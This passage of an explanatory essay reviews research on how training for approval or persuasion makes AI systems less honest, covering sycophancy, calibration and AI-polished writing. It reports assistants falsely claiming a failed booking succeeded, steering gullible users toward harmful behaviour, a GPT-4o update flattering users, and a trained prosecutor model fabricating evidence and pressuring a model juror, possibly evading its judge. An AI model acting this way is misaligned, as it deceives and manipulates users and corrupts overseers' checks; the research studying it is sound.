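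In one task, the user asks the assistant to book a restaurant table, and the booking system fails. The user cannot see the error message, which includes an instruction to the assistant not to give false information. After training, the assistant often said it had made the booking. This is the hidden failure from Lang and colleagues' theory, and here it emerged from training although nobody had written it into the reward.

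In another task, users talked about personal problems, and only some of them gave positive feedback when the assistant encouraged harmful behaviour. The assistant's stored notes hinted at which users would do this. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them, while still giving the others sensible advice. Williams and colleagues give the example of a chef who has been shouting at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the assistant suggested looking for the causes of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it said that his staff were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

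Average test results can hide this behaviour. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and in the 2% case there was no difference. So a model that scores well on average may still be unreliable with users it has learned to treat differently.

Some simple safeguards that the researchers expected to work only partly did. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, hardly reduced the harmful advice, but it improved scores on the safety tests. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of making them. For instance, it warned a film lover that a festival weekend of subtitles might be tiring. When the researchers gave trained models a private space to reason in, the most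 noticeable feature of the reasoning was its strong bias towards justifying whatever the training had rewarded.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users, and they say that testing on real users would have been costly and might have been unethical. They chose situations where they expected trouble and wrote the instructions that made simulated users easy to please. The experiments therefore show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often real feedback would produce it.

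### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several rewards at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback.

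The update had generally done well in automatic tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that its behaviour seemed slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test to check their impression against, and it relied on the users' response instead. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised to give testers' impressions more weight.

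OpenAI's account is an early assessment by the company responsible, and several things changed at once, so nobody can say how much the clicks contributed. OpenAI also published no accuracy measurements. Still, the case shows that real users can approve of a change that the developer soon regards as harmful, and that a few experienced people noticed a problem that did not appear in the approval figures.

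### Choosing the most persuasive reply

People did supply the reward in the largest study of persuasion, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed political questions with one of 19 models, which had instructions to argue for a given position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted nine minutes. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

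To make the models more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the participant's opinion. At each turn, the participant saw only the highest-scoring of 12 candidate replies in one study and of 20 in the next. This is the simplest method that Gao and colleagues examined, and it leaves the language model itself unchanged.

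Using a reward model to choose replies added 2.32 points to an average shift of 7.3 for two open models, the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The smaller model became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For the commercial models, which included GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, it added only 0.63 points to a shift of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the companies' own training had made these models' replies more alike, so the reward model had less variety to choose from.

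### Facts as a means of persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues also gave the models eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Moral appeals did worse than the plain instruction. Adapting the argument to what the model knew about the listener added less than half a point.

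The researchers then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Strategies that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points. Across all conditions, information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

Density explains less of the reward model's effect. Selecting replies added only 1.15 claims per conversation in the open models, which at 0.3 points per claim accounts for about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain. Most of the gain must have come from something else, unless the claims in the selected replies were unusually effective. The researchers also varied the strategies rather than the number of claims itself, so part of the relationship between density and persuasion may come from other features that fact-filled arguments share.

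A model with web access rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with professional fact-checkers' ratings on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, but most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Shift in opinion (points) | Share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses replies (open models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
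| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Ten times more computation in initial training (open models) | +1.83 | higher |

The last row is an exception. Among models with the same later training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, so a model can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. The GPT-4o comparison shows the largest fall, but OpenAI has not said what it changed between the two versions, and the newer one came a month before the sycophantic update.

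Instructing the model to give facts also lowered its accuracy. With that instruction, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. The instruction therefore exposed people to at least nine inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about two. If the conversation lasted nine minutes, they had about 20 seconds to consider each claim.

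The inaccurate claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make things up, its arguments became no more persuasive, though this was a mild test because accuracy fell by only 2.5 points. Conversations with more false claims also did not shift opinions further once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims. The results suggest that models under pressure to produce many facts run out of accurate ones.

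A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the first study still showed between 36 and 42% of the original shift in opinion. However, most of the positions concerned policy issues with no established right answer, so the study cannot show whether people had become worse at recognising a wrong claim.

### A conflicting result

Dalmiere and colleagues studied successive training stages and found that imitation made a model more persuasive but preference training did not. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost the reverse. In their study, imitation produced no measurable gain in persuasiveness, while the reward model increased it.

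The models' different starting points may be part of the explanation. Dalmiere and colleagues' model had just been trained on conspiracy websites, so it had a lot to gain from better examples, whereas the open models in the British study already had ordinary conversational training. Dalmiere and colleagues also reused the first stage's arguments in the second. The British study's reward model learned from tens of thousands of real conversations and judged the replies just before participants read them.

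The lack of an effect is also uncertain. With about 175 people in each group, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of roughly 0.18 standard deviations to a gain of 0.24. The researchers warn that they have not shown the two stages to be equivalent, and they did not preregister their plan. In their study, GPT-4 was no more persuasive than a neutral text, even when it had personal information about the reader. That is hard to reconcile with the British study, where reading a single 200-word message from GPT-4o shifted opinions by 6.1 points.

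### Winning over a sceptical juror

Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model to choose between replies, whereas Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used reinforcement learning to change the model itself. They used 1,221 cases from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. A small model, Qwen3 with four or eight billion parameters, played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence. A larger model played a juror and gave a probability of conviction after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was the change in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

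The fixed list makes invention easy to detect, because any evidence that isn't on it is a fabrication. Political arguments offer no such test.

When the juror started at a 10% probability of conviction, the untrained four-billion-parameter prosecutor raised that probability by an average of 49 percentage points. After 100 steps of training, the average increase was 86 points, to about 96%, which leaves little room for the verdict to depend on the strength of the case. The number of fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The prosecutor also misrepresented real evidence more often and pressured the juror with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". It also fabricated more when selling a house and giving nutrition advice, although it had not trained on either task.

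Prosecutors trained on a neutral juror, who began at 50%, fabricated evidence in 73% of trials, while those trained on the sceptical juror did so in nearly all trials. An expert who hears a heterodox claim is much more like the sceptical juror. If developers rewarded a model for convincing such experts, it might learn to invent support even for true claims, because the experts' doubts make honest evidence less effective.

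In Wei and colleagues' data, fabrication and some legitimate strategies, including logical argument, were among those most strongly associated with a large shift in the juror's belief. That seems to contradict the British study, where false claims were not especially persuasive. The fixed list of evidence may explain the difference. A model arguing about politics can nearly always find another true fact, but a prosecutor who has used all the evidence on the list can add more only by inventing it.

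### Whether the model recognises its own inventions

Wei and colleagues collected fabricated claims from early, middle and late in training and asked each version of the prosecutor whether they were true. Later versions accepted more of the same fabrications as genuine evidence. They made more mistakes when asked mid-trial than when asked the question on its own. The model therefore failed to recognise some of the fabrications as false, so these were not deliberate deception.

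The shop assistants, by contrast, seemed to retain most of their ability to tell what was true but to stop reporting it. This could be because an assistant had to look up one entry in a table, while the prosecutor had to decide whether a plausible detail appeared anywhere in a list of evidence. But a further experiment suggests this difference matters less than one might expect. Wei and colleagues gave the prosecutor extra training in spotting fabrications until it did so almost perfectly, but it still used misleading strategies about as often as before.

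Other remedies had mixed results. Describing the forbidden strategies in the prosecutor's instructions and training on examples of honest argument both helped at first, but most of the benefit disappeared once the model was trained for persuasion. Deducting points for each misleading strategy worked better. After 200 steps, this penalty had cut the number of misleading strategies by more than half, and by up to 72% when combined with honest examples from a stronger model. But persuasiveness rose by only about a quarter with the penalty alone, compared with three quarters or more without it. The penalty was better at removing pressure on the juror than at removing falsehoods.

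The same model played the juror, identified the misleading strategies to be penalized, and counted them again at the end. A prosecutor that learned to phrase fabrications so that this model missed them would have received the same credit as one that stopped fabricating. Independent human auditors could tell the two apart.

### What an AI listener leaves untested

Nobody has shown that the trained prosecutor would convince a person, and *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) gives a reason to doubt it. The study used arguments from ChangeMyView, an internet forum where people post an opinion, invite objections and mark the replies that change their minds. Eight language models played the original poster and judged whether each reply would have changed their mind. Their agreement with the real posters was between 0.08 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.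 The models agreed with one another much more than with people.

Low agreement alone doesn't prove that models are poor substitutes for human listeners, because another person might also struggle to guess what changed a stranger's mind. How the models and people differed is more informative. People responded better to replies that brought in new material and used definite language, while models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. Models also gave more weight to signs of credibility and less to emotional appeals than people did. But longer replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both, so supplying a lot of information probably helps with either audience.

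A human juror might therefore be harder or easier to convince than the model. Wei and colleagues found that the late fabrications were easier to recognise than the early ones, which suggests that the prosecutor had learned to invent more evidence without making it more believable. A person with the list of evidence might catch most of the fabrications. The model juror also heard no defence, whereas debate training lets a critic answer. A phrase like "I urge you to update your belief" may work on a model that has to report a probability after every round, but it could easily make a person suspicious.

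## Does a confident tone still indicate that the speaker is right?

People usually find a speaker more believable when the speaker sounds sure, a shortcut that psychologists call the confidence heuristic. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, so when this adviser gave stocks a 70% chance of rising, roughly 70% of them did. The other gave more extreme estimates and was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and in the last two, that adviser's confidence affected how knowledgeable the adviser seemed to them.

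Listeners trust a confident speaker less after catching her in a mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, tested this with two witnesses to a car accident. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, the confident witness seemed more credible at first. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unsure witness more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude from similar experiments that people treat confidence as a valid cue when they have nothing else to go on, but once they have seen how well a speaker's confidence matches her accuracy, they rely on that instead.

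*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation left little room for doubt.

An eyewitness's confidence is informative only when the witness first identifies a suspect, according to a review by the psychologists John Wixted and Gary Wells described in Neuroscience News' *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications*. By the time of a trial, the witness may have identified the same person several times and grown surer each time without remembering anything more. The identification procedure also matters. Wixted and Wells (2017) write that many older police procedures seemed designed to produce confident mistakes. A modern photo lineup places the suspect among at least five people known to be innocent, so a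 witness who guesses will probably choose one of them. *The Curious Complexity between Confidence and Accuracy in Reports from Memory* (2013) warns that some confident witnesses are wrong even under good conditions.

Training a language model to sound sure could, like those repeated identifications, increase confidence without adding evidence.

### Probabilities and words

A language model's confidence can mean either the probability it assigns to an answer or how sure its wording sounds. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it computes a probability for each option. A researcher with the right access can read these probabilities, but a user normally sees only the words. A model that gives option C a probability of 46% may still write "The answer is C" and explain why without expressing any doubt.

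Researchers usually measure calibration by expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident in 60 of its answers, and 42 of those (70%) are right. It is 60% confident in the other 40, and 24 of those (60%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

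A low ECE does not guarantee that confidence is useful. The model got 66 answers right, so if it had claimed 66% confidence in every answer, its ECE would have been zero, but its confidence would not have helped anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Researchers measure how well confidence separates the two with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The model in the example scores about 0.55.

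For an expert, poor discrimination (confidence that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones) is a worse fault than poor calibration. If a model is 95% confident when it is right and 85% confident when it is wrong, it is badly calibrated, but anyone who learns the pattern can correct for it. If it is 95% confident either way, its confidence can't help the expert tell which answers are right.

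### What post-training does to the probabilities

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's confidence matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions much better before post-training than after. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes this as a general pattern, in which post-training hurts calibration even when accuracy improves.

Training can make a model's confidence unreliable even without human raters. Suppose that among questions that look alike to a model, the answer is A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. While the model is learning to predict text, its average penalty is lowest when it gives A a probability of 60%. If a developer then gives the model one point for each correct answer, answering A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time earns an average of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 points, while always answering A earns 0.6. Training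 therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%. The model becomes more accurate, but its probability for A no longer matches how often A is right.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of a small model, Mistral-7B. The original version and one trained to imitate good answers had both been trained with proper loss functions. Both were better calibrated than the third version, which was trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and was significantly miscalibrated.

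Post-training is only one influence on calibration, which varies widely between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested two OpenAI models on questions from the American medical licensing exam. Among answers to which GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 96%, 93% were right. For its predecessor, GPT-3.5, only 55% of answers with a similar probability were right.

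The chat format may also be partly responsible for models' overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies had tested post-trained models only in that format, so nobody knew how much it contributed. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that these models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it. This is another reason to check a chatbot's claim outside the conversation that produced it.

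### Why confident wording wins approval

Raters see a model's tone but not its probabilities. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied how assertive answers were and found that raters perceived fewer factual errors in the assertive ones. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that human preference datasets used in post-training were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. Reward models can inherit this bias. Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models favoured answers with high stated confidence, regardless of quality.

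Even a mild bias among raters towards assertive answers could make tone a poor guide to correctness. Suppose raters choose the more assertive of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. Under the standard Bradley-Terry model, a reward model trained on their choices will score the assertive answer about 0.4 points higher. Unless something else in the training penalises misplaced confidence, a language model trained with that reward model will tend to word right and wrong answers equally assertively, and the likelihood ratio of a confident tone as evidence of correctness will be close to 1.

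Hedging especially disadvantages claims that are correct but unorthodox. An honest writer making a surprising claim usually has more to hedge than someone giving a textbook answer, and so loses more of the advantage of sounding confident.

### What readers infer from the words

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a model's answers convey its internal confidence to readers. The study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, involved 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and usually an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The first experiment used the models' normal explanations. The table gives the AUC of each model's own probabilities and of the readers' estimates.

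| | Model's probabilities | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but the prose conveyed little of that information. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may have made this overestimate larger. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63% right, and readers had no reason to expect such hard questions. This selection would not explain why readers struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones.

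In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" in answers of three lengths. Readers trusted the unsure answers less, but they also trusted longer explanations more. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and the short ones 34. The extra text did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and how sure it was, a difference too small to count as evidence that either was better.

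Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer, such as "not sure" for a low probability. In these ratings, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So readers can use expressions of doubt when the wording matches the model's probability. However, this was a simulation from existing ratings, and nobody tested a model whose wording was set this way.

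Readers in the multiple-choice experiments also gave their own answers, which did not become more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know a better one. Most lacked specialist knowledge. Those who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were not significantly better at judging GPT-3.5's answers, but self-ratings are a poor measure of expertise.

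The experiment can't show that RLHF caused the overconfident prose, because the researchers did not compare models before and after RLHF. They suggest it as one possible cause. Another is that a model produces text that fits what it has already written, so an explanation that follows an answer tends to support that answer.

### How often current models guess

The models in these studies are old. For current models, the most useful evidence comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions on a wide range of topics and lets models decline to answer. The company reports a "hallucination rate":

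hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined).

When models can't answer a question correctly, they sometimes guess instead of admitting that they don't know. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that in late October, guesses made up 4% of such failures for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

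A rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. The overall test score is the percentage of questions right minus the percentage wrong, which gives the following approximate results for three of the models.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of answers given that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
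| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 79% |

Opus 5.5 knows more of the answers than either Gemini model, but an answer from it is less likely to be right.

Giving a straight answer is a sign of confidence, and these rates allow a rough estimate of how well it indicates that the answer is right. If a model never withholds an answer it would have got right, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the hallucination rate, which gives 25 for Argon, about 9 for Carbon, 2 for Opus 5.5 and 1.7 for GPT-6.2 Astra. On the medical scale of Parikh and colleagues, a straight answer is strong evidence from one leading model, Argon, but almost none from another, GPT-6.2 Astra. Assuming that models withhold no correct answers favours cautious models, which probably do withhold some.

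A user therefore has to judge confidence separately for each model, and even for each version. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's guessing rate had dropped from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, the next Astra model guessed more often again. The rate also depends on the test. Argon scored 15% in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and 4% a month later, after Artificial Analysis had updated the questions. A low rate does not show that a model knows much, because a model could reach zero by declining every question. The lowest rate that Artificial Analysis lists, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

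### Rewarding accurate confidence

Models guess partly because developers' tests reward it. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* explains, most tests give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points more on average than admitting ignorance. If tests deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average, and guessing would raise the average score only when the model had a better than 50% chance of being right.

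Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward used in training. Their model gives an answer and a number, q, for how likely the answer is to be right. Its reward is

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q = p, and it then equals p². An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 if the model states 70%, but only 0.40 if it claims certainty. Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

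A model could game earlier methods that rewarded only calibration by giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. Adding a reward for correctness does not fix this if the calibration penalty is logarithmic, even though that penalty is also a proper scoring rule. With that combination, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

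Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the facts it needed. They then tested it on those questions and on six other datasets.

| Reward in training | Accuracy | ECE | AUC | ECE on other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
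| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for correctness got 63% of the answers right, so its ECE of 0.37 is what it would score if it always claimed complete certainty. Its AUC of 0.50 is consistent with that. The new reward made the model's confidence informative and reduced accuracy by less than one point. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the new reward lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. Telling the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence helped much less, lowering the ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

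Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tried a related reward that gave a model one point for a correct answer, nothing for declining and a penalty for an error. With a penalty of λ points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), so if λ is 9, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. Leng and colleagues adjusted RLHF to correct its preference for high confidence, which reduced calibration error without much loss of performance. Training can therefore make a confident tone a more or less reliable sign of correctness, depending on what the developer rewards.

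The repair is incomplete, since an ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. Damani and colleagues also found that their model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another. They trained it to state its confidence as a number, so their results don't show whether the tone of a long argument would become more honest.

Correct heterodox claims are even harder to identify. This kind of training needs an answer key, and a mistaken consensus in the key would do the same harm as one in Liang and colleagues' simulator. Even with a perfect key, a model can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on heterodox claims. Suppose a model is 90% confident in each of 1,000 claims, of which 980 are conventional and 20 are heterodox. If 893 of the conventional claims and seven of the heterodox ones are true, the model looks perfectly calibrated because exactly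 90% of its claims are true. Yet only 35% of its heterodox claims are true. To judge how far to trust the model's confidence in a heterodox claim, an expert would need its record on heterodox claims alone.

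## Does clear and polished writing still indicate good work?

Writing clearly used to take time and some understanding of the subject, unlike sounding confident, which takes no effort. Clear prose helped Yitang Zhang, an unknown lecturer, get his paper on prime gaps considered quickly. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether polished writing is still a sign of good research now that chatbots can do the polishing.

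Their study, published in *Science*, covers 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints come from the repositories arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law).

### How the study measured AI use and writing

To work out which authors had used AI, the researchers took 2,000 abstracts a month from each repository, all from January to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite these abstracts and compared the words in the two versions. From this they could calculate how likely a person was to write a given sentence, P(x), and how likely the AI was to write it, Q(x). For each later abstract, they estimated α, the share of sentences that AI had written or altered, by finding the value that maximises

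Σ log[(1 − α) P(x) + α Q(x)],

where the sum runs over the abstract's sentences. They counted a paper as AI-assisted if α was above 0.1.

They measured the writing with the Flesch Reading Ease score, an old formula based on the length of words and sentences, and reversed its sign so that harder text scores higher:

complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835.

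A score ten points higher means about ten more words in each sentence, or one extra syllable in every eight or nine words. The researchers used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a proxy for a paper's quality.

They also examined 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference that makes its reviews public even for rejected papers. They measured quality by the reviewers' scores, from 1 to 10.

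### The reversal

AI-assisted abstracts were more complex on average in all three repositories. Greater complexity was associated with a higher chance of publication for papers written without AI, but a lower chance for AI-assisted papers. The relationship between complexity and ICLR scores reversed in the same way.

The article's supplement gives the size of these effects. The table converts the supplement's coefficients into the change associated with a ten-point increase in complexity. The adjusted figures control for a paper's field and the month it appeared.

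| | Without AI | AI-assisted | Without AI, adjusted | AI-assisted, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, odds of publication | +4% | −9% | +2% | −2% |
| bioRxiv, odds of publication | +2% | −4% | +2% | −2% |
| SSRN, odds of publication | +8% | −5% | +6% | −3% |
| ICLR, review score | +0.05 | −0.03 | | |

These effects are small. For an arXiv paper with an even chance of publication, ten more points of complexity raised that chance to about 51% if the paper was written without AI and lowered it to about 48% if it was written with AI. After adjustment, the figures are 50.5% and 49.5%. Likelihood ratios this close to 1 are minimal by Parikh and colleagues' standard, so complexity was a very weak sign of merit even in papers written without AI.

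On arXiv, the adjustment removes most of the reversal. Timing is probably one reason, because a preprint from 2024 had only months to be published before the data ended, and AI use was spreading over the same period. The difference between the two groups remains statistically significant in every repository, but this shows only that complexity had a different effect in each group, not that it counted against AI-assisted papers. After adjustment, its effect on those papers is close to zero.

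### What the reversal means

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-generated language often disguises weak science. Their data do not quite support this, because they measure quality by publication and review scores, which depend on reviewers' judgments. If the prose had disguised the weakness, reviewers should have approved these papers more often, but they approved them less often. Reviewers either recognized the weakness despite the prose or disliked the prose. To show that the prose fooled them, a study would need a measure of quality that does not depend on reviewers, such as whether other laboratories could reproduce the results. Publication is an especially poor measure of quality for work that is correct but unorthodox, such as Shechtman's paper on quasicrystals, which was rejected.

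Complexity is also different from clarity. The Flesch formula counts syllables, so it cannot distinguish a precise technical term from padding. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study of submissions to the management journal *Organization Science*, uses the same score in its appendix to measure writing quality, but counts text that is easier to read as better, whereas the other group of researchers treated complexity as a traditional sign of merit.

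The two studies agree, however, that the chatbots of that period made writing more polished but less clear. In *Labor market signals*, Abbas Nejad of Tilburg University and colleagues found the same effect in cover letters. AI reduced grammatical errors but made the letters harder to read because it used longer words.

Reviewers may have disliked the style itself. In Kusumegi and colleagues' data, word length accounted for most of the reversal and sentence length for little. The reversal also appeared for promotional words and for present participial clauses, such as "highlighting the need for further work". These clauses were about twice as common in AI-assisted arXiv abstracts as in others. Many readers now associate this style with chatbots. Among AI-assisted papers, a more complex abstract may be one that the AI wrote more of. Its author may also have put less work into the research,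 or reviewers may have recognised the style and marked the paper down. The study can't separate these explanations.

The study also cannot identify AI use reliably. Its estimates agreed fairly well with those of GPTZero, a commercial detector (a correlation of 0.64), but poorly with those of another detector (0.15 to 0.30). The researchers acknowledge that they almost certainly missed authors who heavily edited the AI's text. The AI-assisted group therefore overrepresents people who edited little, and they may have been careless in other ways.

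The coefficients partly support this explanation. Before adjustment, they imply that AI-assisted arXiv papers with a reading-ease score above about 33 were slightly more likely to be published than equally readable papers written without AI. At ICLR, AI-assisted papers had the advantage above a score of about 30. If AI use itself were the problem, the easier-to-read papers should have done worse too.

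Cui and colleagues found that workers on Freelancer.com sent more than three quarters of AI-written cover letters within a minute of generating them. When a worker spent about three minutes longer editing a letter, her chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher. The average chance was 0.44%. She may have spent longer on the jobs that suited her best, so the editing may not have caused the difference.

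### Later evidence from a journal

Kusumegi and colleagues' data end before the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. Gartenberg and colleagues had more recent data, covering 6,957 submissions to one journal and 10,389 reviews. The submissions run from January 2021 to February 2026, according to Rediff's *AI Impact* (2026). They include papers the journal rejected, which a study of published articles would miss.

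Submissions rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release, and the quality of the writing fell. Gartenberg and colleagues attribute nearly all of both changes to AI-generated text. Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III* reports that editors rejected the great majority of AI-written papers without sending them to referees, and rarely invited revisions.

AI-written prose did not persuade the editors at this journal, but they still had to handle many more papers. In the preprint study, researchers who started using AI posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than comparable researchers who did not. Some may have adopted AI because they were already about to write more, and Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the increase.

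### Job applications

The cover-letter research uses a better measure of quality than publication, because employers on Freelancer.com rate workers after seeing the finished job. Cover letters also mattered a great deal on the site. Anaïs Galdin told the Tuck School of Business that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes.

Galdin and Silbert had an AI system score letters from 0 to 18 on nine criteria. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker understood the task. The other four covered general qualities such as correct English and a professional tone. Before ChatGPT, employers on this website paid more for tailored letters, but the researchers found no significant premium for the general qualities. Employers wanted evidence that the worker had read the job description and thought about it.

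AI also made a strong application letter easy to produce. The average letter scored 5.2 before ChatGPT, and letters written with the job website's AI tool scored 11.9. Before ChatGPT, a hired worker whose letter scored three points higher was about five percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Afterward, there was no relationship between a worker's letter score and that outcome.

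The letters' scores varied more than before, so employers could still tell a better letter from a worse one, but the difference no longer indicated anything about the worker. The time a worker spent on an application still predicted success, but employers could not see that time and could no longer infer it from the letter.

Galdin and Silbert's model explains why the letters had been informative. Each worker knows her own ability and how much time and trouble the job would take her. She chooses a price and how much effort to put into her letter. As in Spence's theory of signalling, effort comes more easily to able workers, so they write better letters on average, though luck also affects a letter's quality. The employer sees each worker's price, letter and other facts such as her reputation. He infers her ability from these and hires whoever seems the best value, or nobody.

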